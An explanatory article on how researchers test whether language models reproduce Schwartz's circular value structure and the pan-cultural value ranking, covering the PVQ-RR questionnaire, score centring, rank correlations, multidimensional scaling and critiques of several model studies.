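# Shared circular structure and shared value priorities in language model answers

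## The Schwartz values and the questionnaire that measures them

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published a theory of basic human values in 1992 that researchers across the social sciences now use. Psychologists who follow him make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that values are structured as a circle, on which neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. The second is that people in most societies rank the values in much the same order of importance.

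Researchers have begun to give Schwartz's questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and to compare the answers with human ones. When they conclude that a model has human-like values, they may mean that its answers show the same circle or the same ranking, and the evidence for each is different. The ranking comes from the average score for each value. The circle comes from how the scores vary together. Respondents who care more than others about one value also tend to care more about its neighbours and less about its opposites. Claims that models differ from humans can be just as ambiguous. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) remarks that models which complete the standard questionnaire "diverge from human baselines", but that phrase alone does not settle whether they diverge in the ranking, the circle or both.

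### What Schwartz means by a value

Schwartz defines a value as a goal that a person holds across situations, that varies in importance, and that guides how the person lives. Security is a value, for example, whereas wanting a better lock for the back door is a goal tied to one situation. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) traces values to the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with other people, and the need of groups to survive and do well. Because these needs are universal, Schwartz expects people in all cultures to recognise the values. This reasoning does not apply to a language model, which has no biological needs and no group to keep alive. If a model's answers show the circular structure or the value priorities that people share, the most likely source is the human writing in its training data.

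Schwartz's 1992 theory arranges ten values in a circle, in this order: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, tradition, conformity, benevolence and universalism. Tradition and conformity share a wedge, with tradition on the outside, and universalism is next to self-direction. The order depends on whether a person can pursue two goals in the same act. For example, defying an authority serves both self-direction and stimulation but goes against conformity, so the first two are neighbours and conformity lies across the circle from them.

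Two oppositions run through the whole arrangement:

- **Openness to change against conservation.** Independent thought, novelty and challenge (self-direction, stimulation) pull against order, self-restriction and the preservation of the past (security, conformity, tradition).
- **Self-transcendence against self-enhancement.** Concern for the welfare of others (benevolence, universalism) pulls against the pursuit of one's own success and dominance (achievement, power).

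Hedonism has something of both openness to change and self-enhancement, and sits between them.

Schwartz compares the circle to the colour wheel, where one hue shades into the next and any division into named colours is partly a matter of convenience. On this basis, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, divided the same circle into 19 narrower values and tested them on 6,059 people in ten countries. Narrower values can reveal differences that a single score would hide. In an earlier study in Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for the security of society strongly predicted whether people thought immigration had bad consequences, but concern for personal security did not.

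The table gives the 19 values in circular order. The last row is next to the first.

| Refined value | Goal | Value of 1992 | Broader group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction–thought | Freedom to develop one's own ideas and abilities | Self-direction | Openness to change |
| Self-direction–action | Freedom to decide what one does | Self-direction | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and change | Stimulation | Openness to change |
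| Hedonism | Pleasure | Hedonism | Border of openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement | Self-enhancement |
| Power–dominance | Control over people | Power | Self-enhancement |
| Power–resources | Control over material and social resources | Power | Self-enhancement |
| Face | A good public image, no humiliation | New as a separate value | Border of self-enhancement and conservation |
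| Security–personal | Safety in one's own surroundings | Security | Conservation |
| Security–societal | Safety and stability in the wider society | Security | Conservation |
| Tradition | Upkeep of cultural, family or religious traditions | Tradition | Conservation |
| Conformity–rules | Compliance with rules, laws and obligations | Conformity | Conservation |
| Conformity–interpersonal | Not upsetting or harming other people | Conformity | Conservation |
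| Humility | Recognition of one's own insignificance in the larger scheme | New as a separate value | Border of conservation and self-transcendence |
| Universalism–nature | Preservation of the natural environment | Universalism | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism–concern | Equality, justice and protection for everyone | Universalism | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism–tolerance | Acceptance of people unlike oneself | Universalism | Self-transcendence |
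| Benevolence–caring | The welfare of people in one's own group | Benevolence | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence–dependability | Being a reliable member of one's own group | Benevolence | Self-transcendence |

This order differs in one respect from the one Schwartz and his co-authors first proposed. They had put universalism beside self-direction, as in the 1992 theory, and benevolence further round towards conformity. In all 15 of their samples, benevolence and universalism changed places, although universalism–tolerance stayed next to self-direction in three. Later work follows the observed order. Anyone who compares a model with "the theoretical circle" therefore has to specify which version, since a model could match one and show a reversal against the other. The theory specifies only the order of the values, so the distances between them need not be equal.

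### The questionnaire

The revised Portrait Value Questionnaire (PVQ-RR) has 57 items, three for each of the 19 values. Each item is one sentence about what matters to another person. Items like "It is important to her to have a good time" measure hedonism, and items like "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" measure conformity. Respondents rate how similar this person is to them from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Only ratings of 1 and 2 indicate dissimilarity. A 3 means "a little like me", and a 5 means "like me".

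The items do not use the word "value". Schwartz chose this indirect method because many people have never put their values into words but can still recognise someone who shares them. The scale has four degrees of similarity and only two of dissimilarity because people tend to think well of most values. Their answers therefore cluster towards the upper end, where finer steps are needed.

A value score is the average of the three ratings for that value. Ratings of 4, 5 and 3 on the hedonism items give a hedonism score of 4.00. With only three items per value, some scores are noisy. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, assess this noise with Cronbach's alpha, a coefficient that approaches 1 when the items for a value rise and fall together across respondents. Alpha averaged 0.70 over the 19 values, but only 0.58 for personal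 security and 0.47 for humility. Humility is the value that the questionnaire measures worst in people, which matters when a model's humility score looks odd. The questionnaire still works well overall. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave the Chinese version to 9,590 people and found that it measured the 19 values consistently.

### Why researchers centre the scores

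Some people choose "like me" for almost everything, and others rarely go above "a little like me". Part of that difference comes from answering habits and has little to do with values. Schwartz also looks past the absolute level of a rating because a decision usually involves a trade-off between values, and how much a person cares about one value relative to the others helps explain the decision.

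Centring removes the absolute level. The researcher takes the average of all 57 ratings that one respondent gave and subtracts it from each of that respondent's 19 value scores. Suppose a respondent's ratings add up to 228. The average is 228 / 57 = 4.00, and four of the 19 values might come out like this:

| Value | Three ratings | Value score | Centred score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence–caring | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | +1.00 |
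| Hedonism | 4, 5, 3 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| Conformity–interpersonal | 4, 3, 3 | 3.33 | −0.67 |
| Power–dominance | 2, 1, 2 | 1.67 | −2.33 |

A more enthusiastic respondent might rate each of the 57 items one point higher. Their raw scores would be 6.00 for benevolence–caring and 2.67 for power–dominance, but their average would also be one point higher, at 5.00, so all their centred scores would match the first respondent's.

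A centred score of zero means the value is of average importance to that respondent. A negative score means it is less important than average, not that the respondent rejects it. The respondent in the table scores −0.67 on conformity–interpersonal but still finds the people in those items somewhat similar to herself. A respondent who gives all 57 items the same rating gets 19 zeros and no ranking of values.

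Centring subtracts the same amount from each of a respondent's scores, and therefore from each of a group's averages, so it cannot change a ranking. It does change the correlations between values across respondents. In raw data, some respondents tend to rate everything high and others everything low, which raises all the correlations and can hide the conflicts between opposite values. Centring removes this effect but introduces a small negative bias. Each respondent's 19 centred scores must add up to zero, so even if the raw scores were uncorrelated and equally variable, every pair of centred values would correlate at −1/18, or about −0.06. This correlation would be the same for neighbouring and opposite values, so it could not produce a circle by itself.

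Borg and Bardi, in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, found that centred ratings give more circular maps of the values than raw ratings do, but also that a person's average rating, which centring removes, can carry real meaning. Schwartz and colleagues mapped the 19 values from uncentred answers in 2012, whereas Schwartz and Cieciuch used centred scores for their map and raw scores for their other structural tests. The scoring manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), gives separate guidance for analyses that need centring and those that do not. A circle found in a model's answers is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers report whether they centred the scores.

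### The human reference data

The data set of Schwartz and Cieciuch is the usual human benchmark for the PVQ-RR. It covers 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, who answered in 32 languages between 2017 and 2020. Canada, Switzerland and Israel each contribute two groups, and Russia contributes three.

The sample is large but not representative. Researchers in each place recruited participants for their own studies and agreed to give Schwartz a copy of the values data in return for the questionnaire. Most groups are convenience samples of people who were easy to reach. Women make up 59 percent of the total, and in Costa Rica, Georgia and English-speaking Canada the average age was under 20. The groups range from 226 people in Romania to 6,867 in the United States, but Schwartz and Cieciuch gave each group equal weight when they pooled the correlations.

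Schwartz and Cieciuch decline to offer these figures as norms, partly because of the sampling and partly for a statistical reason. Average scores for a value such as tradition can be compared between two groups only if people with the same underlying priority would give the same rating in both. The data failed the test of this condition, which is called scalar invariance. They passed a weaker test, or nearly passed it in the case of self-enhancement, which shows that the values mean much the same thing in each group. Schwartz and Cieciuch therefore consider it legitimate to compare the order of the values and their correlations. For the same reason, a comparison between a model's order of values and the common human order is better supported than a claim that a model's tradition score is closer to Sweden's than to Ghana's.

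The data contain both of the human findings against which researchers can test a model:

- **The circle.** In the pooled data the 19 values fell around the circle in the theorised order, with no reversals.
- **The ranking.** Benevolence, self-direction and universalism values came out as the most important and tradition and power as the least, which is broadly the order known as the pan-cultural hierarchy.

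### What counts as a respondent when a model answers

A respondent can be defined in every case as one completed questionnaire, whether a person or a model completed it. Human surveys don't need this definition because each person fills in one questionnaire, but with a model, researchers have to decide what takes the person's place. The 19 value scores from a questionnaire are the respondent's profile, and a group's profile is the average of its members' scores.

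The simplest way to replace human respondents is to give one model the same questionnaire repeatedly. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a researcher who gives it the same 57 items a hundred times can get a hundred slightly different sets of answers. The researcher can also tell the model to answer as a particular person, such as a retired teacher in Lima, and change the description each time. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) describe earlier work of both kinds, in which researchers collected repeated outputs from a model or had it simulate segments of a population. A third option is to treat each model as one respondent, so a study of six models has six respondents.

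These choices determine why respondents differ. Repeated runs differ by chance in the choice of words, personas differ because the model associates different things with a teacher in Lima than with an accountant in Oslo, and models differ because companies built and trained them differently. One completed questionnaire can be enough to rank the values, but correlations need many respondents whose answers differ, since a hundred identical runs would contain no more information about the circle than a single run.

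## What it means for a model to rank values as people do

Researchers need only averages to find a model's value priorities. They score each completed questionnaire, average the scores for each value across all the questionnaires, and list the values from highest average to lowest. They then measure how closely this order agrees with a human one, which they either compute the same way from a sample of people or take from published work. Closer agreement is stronger evidence that the model ranks values as people do.

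The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation coefficient, written ρ. Each value has a rank in both lists. If d is the difference between its two ranks, Σd² is the sum of the squared differences over all the values, and n is the number of values, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Identical lists give a ρ of 1, reversed lists give −1, and unrelated lists give 0 on average. With ten values the denominator is 990, so swapping two adjacent values in one of two identical lists raises Σd² from 0 to 2 and lowers ρ only from 1 to 0.988.

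### The order that most societies share

*Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) provides the evidence for a common human order. Schwartz and Bardi used a questionnaire older than the PVQ-RR. It asks people to rate named values, such as "wealth" or "social justice", as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). The data came from 63 nations in three sets: representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56, and about 19,000 college students from 54. Schwartz and Bardi weighted every nation equally and adjusted the ratings so that each sample averaged 4.00.

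| Value | Average, general population | Rank, general population | Rank, teachers | Rank, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-direction | 4.42 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Universalism | 4.42 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Security | 4.38 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Conformity | 4.19 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Hedonism | 3.73 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stimulation | 3.08 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
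| Tradition | 2.85 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Power | 2.35 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The averages are unevenly spaced. The top five lie within 0.53 of each other, and the differences between self-direction, universalism and security are not statistically significant. A gap of 0.65 between hedonism and stimulation separates the bottom three from the rest.

Schwartz and Bardi tested whether this order describes individual nations or only their average by correlating each nation's averages with those of all the other nations in the same set. They mainly used Pearson's coefficient, which compares the averages themselves instead of their ranks. It was 0.92 for the general population, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students, and at least 0.80 in 83 percent of the samples. The median values of Spearman's coefficient, which compares ranks, were 0.91, 0.88 and 0.82. The students' Spearman coefficient is probably lower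 because of how the averages are spaced. Pearson's coefficient gives a lot of weight to the few values that are far below the others, and nations agree about those. Spearman's gives more weight to the crowded upper half, where a small difference in averages can move a value by several places.

In all the black African samples, and among students in Fiji and the Philippines, conformity came first and self-direction was unusually low. For Ugandan students, the correlation with the pan-cultural hierarchy was only 0.57. But the African samples agreed closely with one another (0.94 for students), so the difference seems to reflect a second shared order, not just noise. A model that put conformity first would differ from the pan-cultural hierarchy but could still resemble some human populations.

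Schwartz and Bardi explain the common order by what a society needs from its members. Most of all, people in families and other close groups have to cooperate. They also have to put effort into work and find new solutions to problems, and they need some room for their own desires or they will stop contributing. Benevolence comes first because it directly supports cooperation. Self-direction motivates people to work and innovate, and it rarely comes at anyone else's expense. Power comes last because people who pursue it often harm or exploit others, although a society has to tolerate some of it to reward individual effort. For the African samples, Schwartz and Bardi suggest that large households with little privacy depend more on conformity. They present this as a plausible account and acknowledge that no definitive evidence supports it.

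Twenty years later, Schwartz and Cieciuch's data from 49 groups, collected with a different questionnaire, showed broadly the same order. The highest-ranked values vary more across cultures than the lowest-ranked ones. In the Chinese data of Wang and colleagues, societal security came first, unlike in other cultures, but stimulation and the two power values came last, as they do elsewhere.

Witte and colleagues (2020) make a more basic criticism of averaging in *Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*. They point out that Schwartz's theory arranges each person's priorities in two dimensions, and that averaging over people reduces them to a single scale from more to less important. Suppose half of a population cares intensely about self-direction and the other half about conformity. Both values would get middling averages, and the ranking would not show the conflict. This limits what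 anyone can infer from a matching ranking, for a model as much as for a nation, although it doesn't refute the finding that national averages resemble one another.

### Four kinds of agreement

When a study reports that a model's values match human ones, it may mean that the two have the same order, the same distances between values, the same level of endorsement or the same top value. These invented averages on the PVQ-RR's six-point scale show how they come apart:

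| | Benevolence | Self-direction | Security | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Model A | 6.0 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Model B | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Model C | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

Model A ranks the values in the same order as people, but it gives the first three almost the same score and puts power at the bottom of the scale. Model B scores every value one point lower than people do, so its order and the gaps between its scores match theirs, and centring would make the scores identical. Model C is the closest to people on most measures but has a different top value.

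Spearman's coefficient measures only the order of the values. Pearson's depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between their scores but not on the absolute sizes, so it would still be 1 if every gap in a model's profile were twice as wide as the human one. Researchers need to compare the centred scores directly to see whether the gaps match, and they need the raw scores to study absolute endorsement.

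Groups of people can also rank values similarly but rate them differently. In Schwartz and Bardi, the teachers' and students' rankings correlate at 0.95, but their average ratings differ significantly on eight of the ten values. American students put power last, as nearly everyone does, but rate it 0.28 higher than students internationally. Teachers in Singapore put security first and benevolence second, but their ranking still correlates at 0.84 with the international ranking for teachers.

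### How a high coefficient can mislead

Two rankings of ten values can correlate well overall even when they disagree about the values in the middle. The American students rank the values in the order benevolence, achievement, hedonism, self-direction, conformity, security, universalism, stimulation, tradition, power. The international student order has the same value in first place and the same three values in the last three places, but the six values between them are in a very different order. The American students place hedonism four places higher and universalism four places lower. The sum of squared rank differences (Σd²) is 42, which gives a ρ of 0.75. Most readers would take that as good agreement, but ρ for the six middle values alone is −0.20.

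This is a general weakness of the coefficient. If a model put benevolence first and stimulation, tradition and power last, in that order, and arranged the other six values at random, ρ would average 0.79. If it put the correct three values at the top, four in the middle and three at the bottom, but shuffled the values within each group, ρ would average 0.89. A coefficient of that size is therefore good evidence that a model's answers separate the values people care about most from those they care about least, but poor evidence about the order within those groups. A statistical test that rejects a random order doesn't help much, because getting the extremes right is enough to pass it. Publishing the whole ranking, or recalculating ρ without the values at the ends, is more informative.

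The choice of items also limits how closely two value rankings can be expected to agree. Schwartz and Bardi randomly split their questionnaire into two equivalent halves 20 times and ranked the values from each half. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.75 to 0.91 across splits. Small differences in ρ between two models are therefore unlikely to mean much.

Ties are a separate problem. A single PVQ-RR questionnaire always produces them, because it has 19 scores to rank and each score, an average of three ratings from 1 to 6, can take only 16 values. Averaging over many respondents breaks most of these ties, but averaging over repeated runs of a model that answers almost identically each time may not.

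Tied values normally get the average of the places they occupy, like the two values at 2.5 in the table above. The simple formula is then no longer exact, and researchers should calculate Pearson's coefficient on the ranks instead. For example, if a model gives nine values the same high score and power a low one, the simple formula puts its agreement with the teachers' ranking at 0.64, but the correct figure is 0.52. Even 0.52 is high for a model that only separates power from the other values. If the analyst's software breaks ties by the order in which the values appear in a file, the result depends on that order as well as on the model's answers. If a model rates every value equally, ρ is undefined.

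### An early comparison of four models

In August 2023, Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, gave the PVQ-RR ten times each to Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They compared each model's average centred score for each of the 19 values with the median of the 49 groups in Schwartz and Cieciuch's data. Newer systems have replaced all four models, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the study shows how easily the different kinds of agreement can be confused.

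All four models scored universalism higher than the human median, and all but GPT-3.5 did the same for self-direction. All four scored achievement, power and face lower. Three also scored security lower, with GPT-3.5 the exception on societal security. The models differed on benevolence and conformity.

Much of what Hadar-Shoval and colleagues call a substantial divergence from human values is a difference in the distances between values, which doesn't change their order. Universalism and self-direction are already near the top of the human ranking, and achievement and power are in its lower half. A model that scores the first pair higher and the second pair lower widens the gaps in the human ranking, as Model A does in the invented example. The low security scores are better evidence of a different order, because security ranks fairly high among people. The tests compare one value at a time,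 so they don't measure how closely the rankings agree as a whole. They also judge each difference against the variation between ten runs of the same model. If those runs are nearly identical, a difference from the human median can be statistically significant even when it is small compared with the differences between countries.

The study also concludes that the questionnaire has "construct validity" for language models. Part of its two-part evidence is a set of factor models, which test whether the items meant to measure a value vary together. The researchers fitted a separate factor model for each of the ten broader values, so this test can't show whether the language models reproduced Schwartz's circle, which describes how the values relate to one another. Only four of the ten values clearly passed. Achievement, hedonism and stimulation had too few items for a test of fit, the model for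 benevolence failed to produce a solution, and power and universalism each missed at least one of the researchers' own thresholds.

The other part is a table of correlations between the values over all 40 questionnaires. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues describe the pattern as similar to Schwartz's model and list several strong correlations, not all of which fit it. A selection from their table shows the problem:

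| Pair of values | Position on the 1992 circle | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity and tradition | Neighbours | +0.62 |
| Benevolence and universalism | Neighbours | +0.45 |
| Self-direction and stimulation | Neighbours | −0.47 |
| Security and conformity | Neighbours | −0.46 |
| Benevolence and conformity | Neighbours | −0.55 |
| Self-direction and security | Opposed | −0.59 |
| Self-direction and conformity | Opposed | +0.20 |

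Three of these five neighbouring pairs have clearly negative correlations, and one opposed pair has a slightly positive one. The study did not test the circular order, and these figures give no reason to think the answers would have passed a test of it.

### Rankings from survey answers and stories

Two studies from 2026 derive Schwartz values from other material. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. Each model answered every question in 625 different situations, or about 150,000 queries per model. The researchers had marked each question as counting for or against one or more of the ten values, and added up the answers accordingly. They scored about 95,000 human respondents the same way.

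The study's scoring method can't show whether models rank values as people do, because it fails to recover the known human order. Stimulation came first in nine of the 12 closed-source models that the study lists individually, including GPT-5. It ranks eighth or ninth in the pan-cultural hierarchy, so the models look very unlike people. But the same method gives universalism, power and conformity as humans' top three values, even though power came last in all three of Schwartz and Bardi's sets. The largest group of human respondents is also hard to interpret, because the text describes it as high in stimulation and self-direction while the accompanying table lists its top values as power, universalism and conformity.

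Zhang and colleagues can compare the overall distance between profiles, since models and people went through the same procedure. Individual people were 0.527 from the human average, and the closed-source models were 0.984 from it. The models' profiles seem to differ from the human average, but this distance combines differences in order, spacing and level, so a model could be far from the human average and still have a perfect rank correlation with it.

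Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, took a less direct route. They asked people in 14 language communities to read summaries of 14 novels and write down the moral of each story, which produced 588 morals. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did the same task for the same summaries, with an instruction to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country. The two models then labelled every moral, human or not, with whichever of the ten Schwartz values it expressed. The percentage of morals that express a value gives a ranking, and Wu and Piper's percentages yield these rank correlations between the models' morals and the human ones:

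| Labelled by | Morals written by | ρ with human morals | Self-direction in human morals | Self-direction in model morals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 0.95 | 16.2% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | Gemini | 0.88 | 16.2% | 33.2% |
| Gemini | GPT-4o | 0.99 | 42.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemini | Gemini | 1.00 | 42.0% | 61.7% |

(A coefficient of 0.867 that Wu and Piper report themselves measures the agreement between the two labellers, not between models and people.)

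A perfect rank correlation does not guarantee that values appear equally often. In the last row, the values have the same order in Gemini's morals as in the human ones, but self-direction appears about 50 percent more often in Gemini's. In general, the models' morals expressed common values such as security and benevolence more often than the human morals did, and rare ones such as power and hedonism less often. By GPT-4o's labels, 35.9 percent of the human morals expressed none of the ten values, compared with 2.6 percent of the models'.

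This is the best evidence in these studies for a shared order, but it has limits. Models did the labelling, and Wu and Piper warn against treating the labels as the truth. Some of the agreement may also come from the stories, because people and models read the same 14 summaries, and a detective story will prompt morals about justice and safety whoever reads it. The human morals also depart from the pan-cultural hierarchy, with security first and benevolence third or fourth. How often a value appears in the morals can differ from how important it is to the people who wrote them.

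### Social desirability

A sceptic might say that a model's ranking shows only which answers people approve of. Companies train chatbots to be helpful and inoffensive, and a respondent with those traits will rate caring for others high and controlling others low. If so, we could learn little from the ranking about what guides the model's other output.

Psychologists have faced the same objection about people. Schwartz and Bardi cite research from Finland and Israel in which people more inclined to present themselves favourably did not consistently rate the top-ranked values as more important. They also cite studies in about 20 countries that link value scores to behaviour, such as voting, choice of occupation and cooperation. If people only claimed to hold these values, their ratings should not predict what they do.

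Neither reply carries over to models easily. The first depends on stable differences between individuals in how much they want to look good, and ten runs of one chatbot have no obvious equivalent. The second depends on behaviour. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues gave their four models two mental-health dilemmas, one between universalism and power and one between self-direction and tradition. The models chose universalism and self-direction in all 80 answers, as their profiles predicted. But choices in a written dilemma are as open to socially desirable answering as responses to a questionnaire. And because every model made the same choices, the test could not show that models with different profiles choose differently.

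The wording of the questionnaire adds to this problem. Rozen and colleagues told each model that its creators had designed it to have a certain personality style, then asked how well each item matched the style those creators wanted. A correct answer therefore describes what the creators would approve of, so the answers can't distinguish the model's priorities from social desirability. Other prompts might produce different rankings, which Rozen and colleagues tested in the six-model experiment described later.

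The human hierarchy is itself a ranking of values by social desirability. Schwartz and Bardi explain it by the values that parents, teachers and leaders have reason to encourage, and they say that such values are socially desirable by definition. A model that had learned only which values people approve of would probably reproduce the pan-cultural hierarchy quite well. This undermines the inference from a shared ranking to a model's underlying priorities, though not the observation that the ranking is shared.

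The objection explains some results better than others. In Wu and Piper's story morals, common values became more common and contested ones rarer, as we would expect if models favour answers people approve of. The differences among the four early models on benevolence are harder to explain this way, since few values are more socially desirable. Zhang and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, the additional training that turns a model that continues text into one that follows requests. Tuning moved the value profile of the Qwen models almost directly towards the human average, but moved that of the earlier Llama models in a considerably different direction. If tuning simply taught every model the answers people approve of, the shifts should have been more alike. This evidence is weak because it relies on the same scoring method that ranks power second among humans.

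## Mapping compatibility and conflict with multidimensional scaling

The circular structure, unlike the ranking, is a claim about correlations across respondents. Respondents who rate a value higher than others do should also rate its neighbours higher and its opposites lower. A set of model answers shares the human structure if the same pairs of values are neighbours and the same pairs are opposites.

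The 19 values form 19 × 18 / 2 = 171 pairs, too many to judge by eye. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) turns the correlations into a map on which strongly correlated values lie close together.

### From answers to a map

A small invented example shows the steps. Three respondents have these centred scores on six values, listed in circular order:

| | Self-direction | Hedonism | Power | Security | Conformity | Benevolence |
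|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent 1 | +2 | +1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Respondent 2 | −1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Respondent 3 | −1 | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |

The first step is to correlate every pair of values across the respondents. Each value here averages zero, which makes the sum short. For self-direction and hedonism, the products of the paired scores are 2, −1 and 2, which add up to 3. The squared scores of each value add up to 6, so the correlation is 3 / 6 = 0.5. The other pairs work the same way:

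| | Self-direction | Hedonism | Power | Security | Conformity | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hedonism | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Power | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Security | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Conformity | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Benevolence | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

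In every row, the correlation falls with distance from the value, is lowest at the opposite value and then rises again, as expected if the values are arranged in a circle.

The second step converts each correlation r into a dissimilarity that grows as r falls, such as 1 − r or √(2(1 − r)). In this example, the second formula gives 1 for neighbours, 1.73 for values two places apart and 2 for opposites. These are the distances between the corners of a regular hexagon with sides of length 1, so placing the six values in order at the corners represents all 15 dissimilarities without error.

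Real data never fit a flat map this well, and an MDS program looks for the arrangement with the least error. The usual measure of error is stress. De Leeuw, in *On Inverse Multidimensional Scaling*, credits it to work that Kruskal published in 1964, and van Eck, Waltman and colleagues (2010), in *A Comparison of Two Techniques for Bibliometric Mapping*, describe the normalised version that most programs minimise:

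σ = Σ(δ̂ᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σδ̂ᵢⱼ²

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between values i and j on the map, δ̂ᵢⱼ is their dissimilarity after any rescaling the method allows, and both sums run over all pairs. Zero stress means the map represents the dissimilarities perfectly. Values arranged in a line can also have zero stress, so it does not show that the values form a circle.

Researchers can choose how much rescaling of the dissimilarities to allow. *smacof Version 2*, a paper about a free MDS package, lists the options from strict to lenient. Ratio scaling preserves the proportions between dissimilarities, interval scaling also allows a constant to be added, and ordinal scaling preserves only their order. Ordinal scaling is common in research on values, and Pellert and colleagues used it for their language model data. Under ordinal scaling, the choice between 1 − r and √(2(1 − r)) doesn't matter, because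 both put the pairs in the same order.

The program also needs a starting arrangement. It moves the points step by step to reduce stress, and it can stop at a map that no small step improves even though a better one exists. For this reason, Van Eck and colleagues ran each analysis from 100 random starts. Schwartz and Cieciuch started from a solution calculated from the data and used an evenly spaced theoretical circle only when the program would not run. Starting from the theoretical circle somewhat favours the theory, so researchers should report it.

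### Comparing a model's map with the human one

Only the distances between points on an MDS map are meaningful. Rotating or reflecting the map leaves its stress unchanged. A Procrustes comparison removes arbitrary differences between two maps by shifting, rotating, reflecting and rescaling the model's map until it lies as close as possible to the human map. Each value on one map is matched to the same value on the other, and the mismatch score is the sum of the squared distances that remain between matched points. If the researcher first brings both maps to a standard size, the score runs from 0 for identical maps to 1 for maps with nothing in common. Otherwise, the score depends on the scale of the maps and cannot be compared across studies.

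Schwartz and Cieciuch instead report Tucker's congruence coefficient, which they calculate separately for the horizontal and vertical axes after the rotation. If x is a value's position along an axis on one map and y its position on the other, then

φ = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²)

By the usual rules of thumb, a coefficient above 0.90 or 0.95 counts as congruent and one below 0.85 as not congruent.

Researchers who say that a model reproduces the circle may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the points form a ring with an empty middle, whatever their labels. A stronger claim is that the values follow the predicted order around the ring. The strongest is that the distances match as well, so that values close together for people are also close together for the model. Schwartz's theory predicts only the order. On the human map, the values inside each broader group are slightly bunched,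 so Schwartz and Cieciuch chose that map as their standard of comparison over an evenly spaced circle.

A count of reversals tests the order directly, and a perfect result is very hard to get by luck. Ignoring rotation and reflection, six values have 60 possible circular orders, ten have 181,440 and 19 have about 3.2 quadrillion. The mismatch score and the congruence coefficient respond mainly to large displacements. The next table gives both for idealised maps on which 19 values lie evenly around a ring:

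| How the model's map differs from the human ring | Average congruence over both axes | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Two neighbours trade places | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Nine pairs of neighbours trade places | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Two nearly opposite values trade places | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| All values lie on a line that reproduces one opposition | 1.00 on one axis, undefined on the other | 0.50 |
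| Random labels (average) | 0.27 | 0.92 |

In the third row, 18 of the 19 values are in the wrong place, yet the maps would still count as congruent. A high coefficient is therefore good evidence for the broad layout of the circle but not for the exact order of the values, so a study that makes claims about that order should report it.

The last row shows why a mismatch score needs to be compared with a chance level. Because the comparison picks the most favourable rotation and reflection, even random labels score below 1. To find the chance level, a researcher repeats the Procrustes comparison thousands of times, shuffling the 19 labels on the model's map each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that fit at least as well as the real labels. For the idealised ring, about one shuffle in 20 gives a mismatch below 0.80, so a score of 0.79 would be statistically significant at the usual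 5 percent level even though the model's map would look almost nothing like people's.

Beating chance is therefore easy. A model whose answers contrasted caring for others with pursuing one's own interests, but did not contrast openness with conservation, would score about 0.50, well above chance. A fairer standard is how closely individual human groups match the pooled human map.

### How a map can mislead

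MDS produces a map from any table of dissimilarities, even a meaningless one, and the map may look round. Suppose a model's repeated runs differ only by chance. All 171 correlations will then be close to one another, and an exact map would have to place every value at the same distance from every other, which is impossible on a flat surface for more than three points. Buja, Logan and colleagues (1994), in *Inequalities and Positive-Definite Functions Arising from a Problem in Multidimensional Scaling*, showed that the best compromise for a very large number of points is a disc that grows denser towards the rim. Their formula puts half of the points in the outer 13 percent of the radius. The normalised stress of such a map is 1 − π²/12, or about 0.18.

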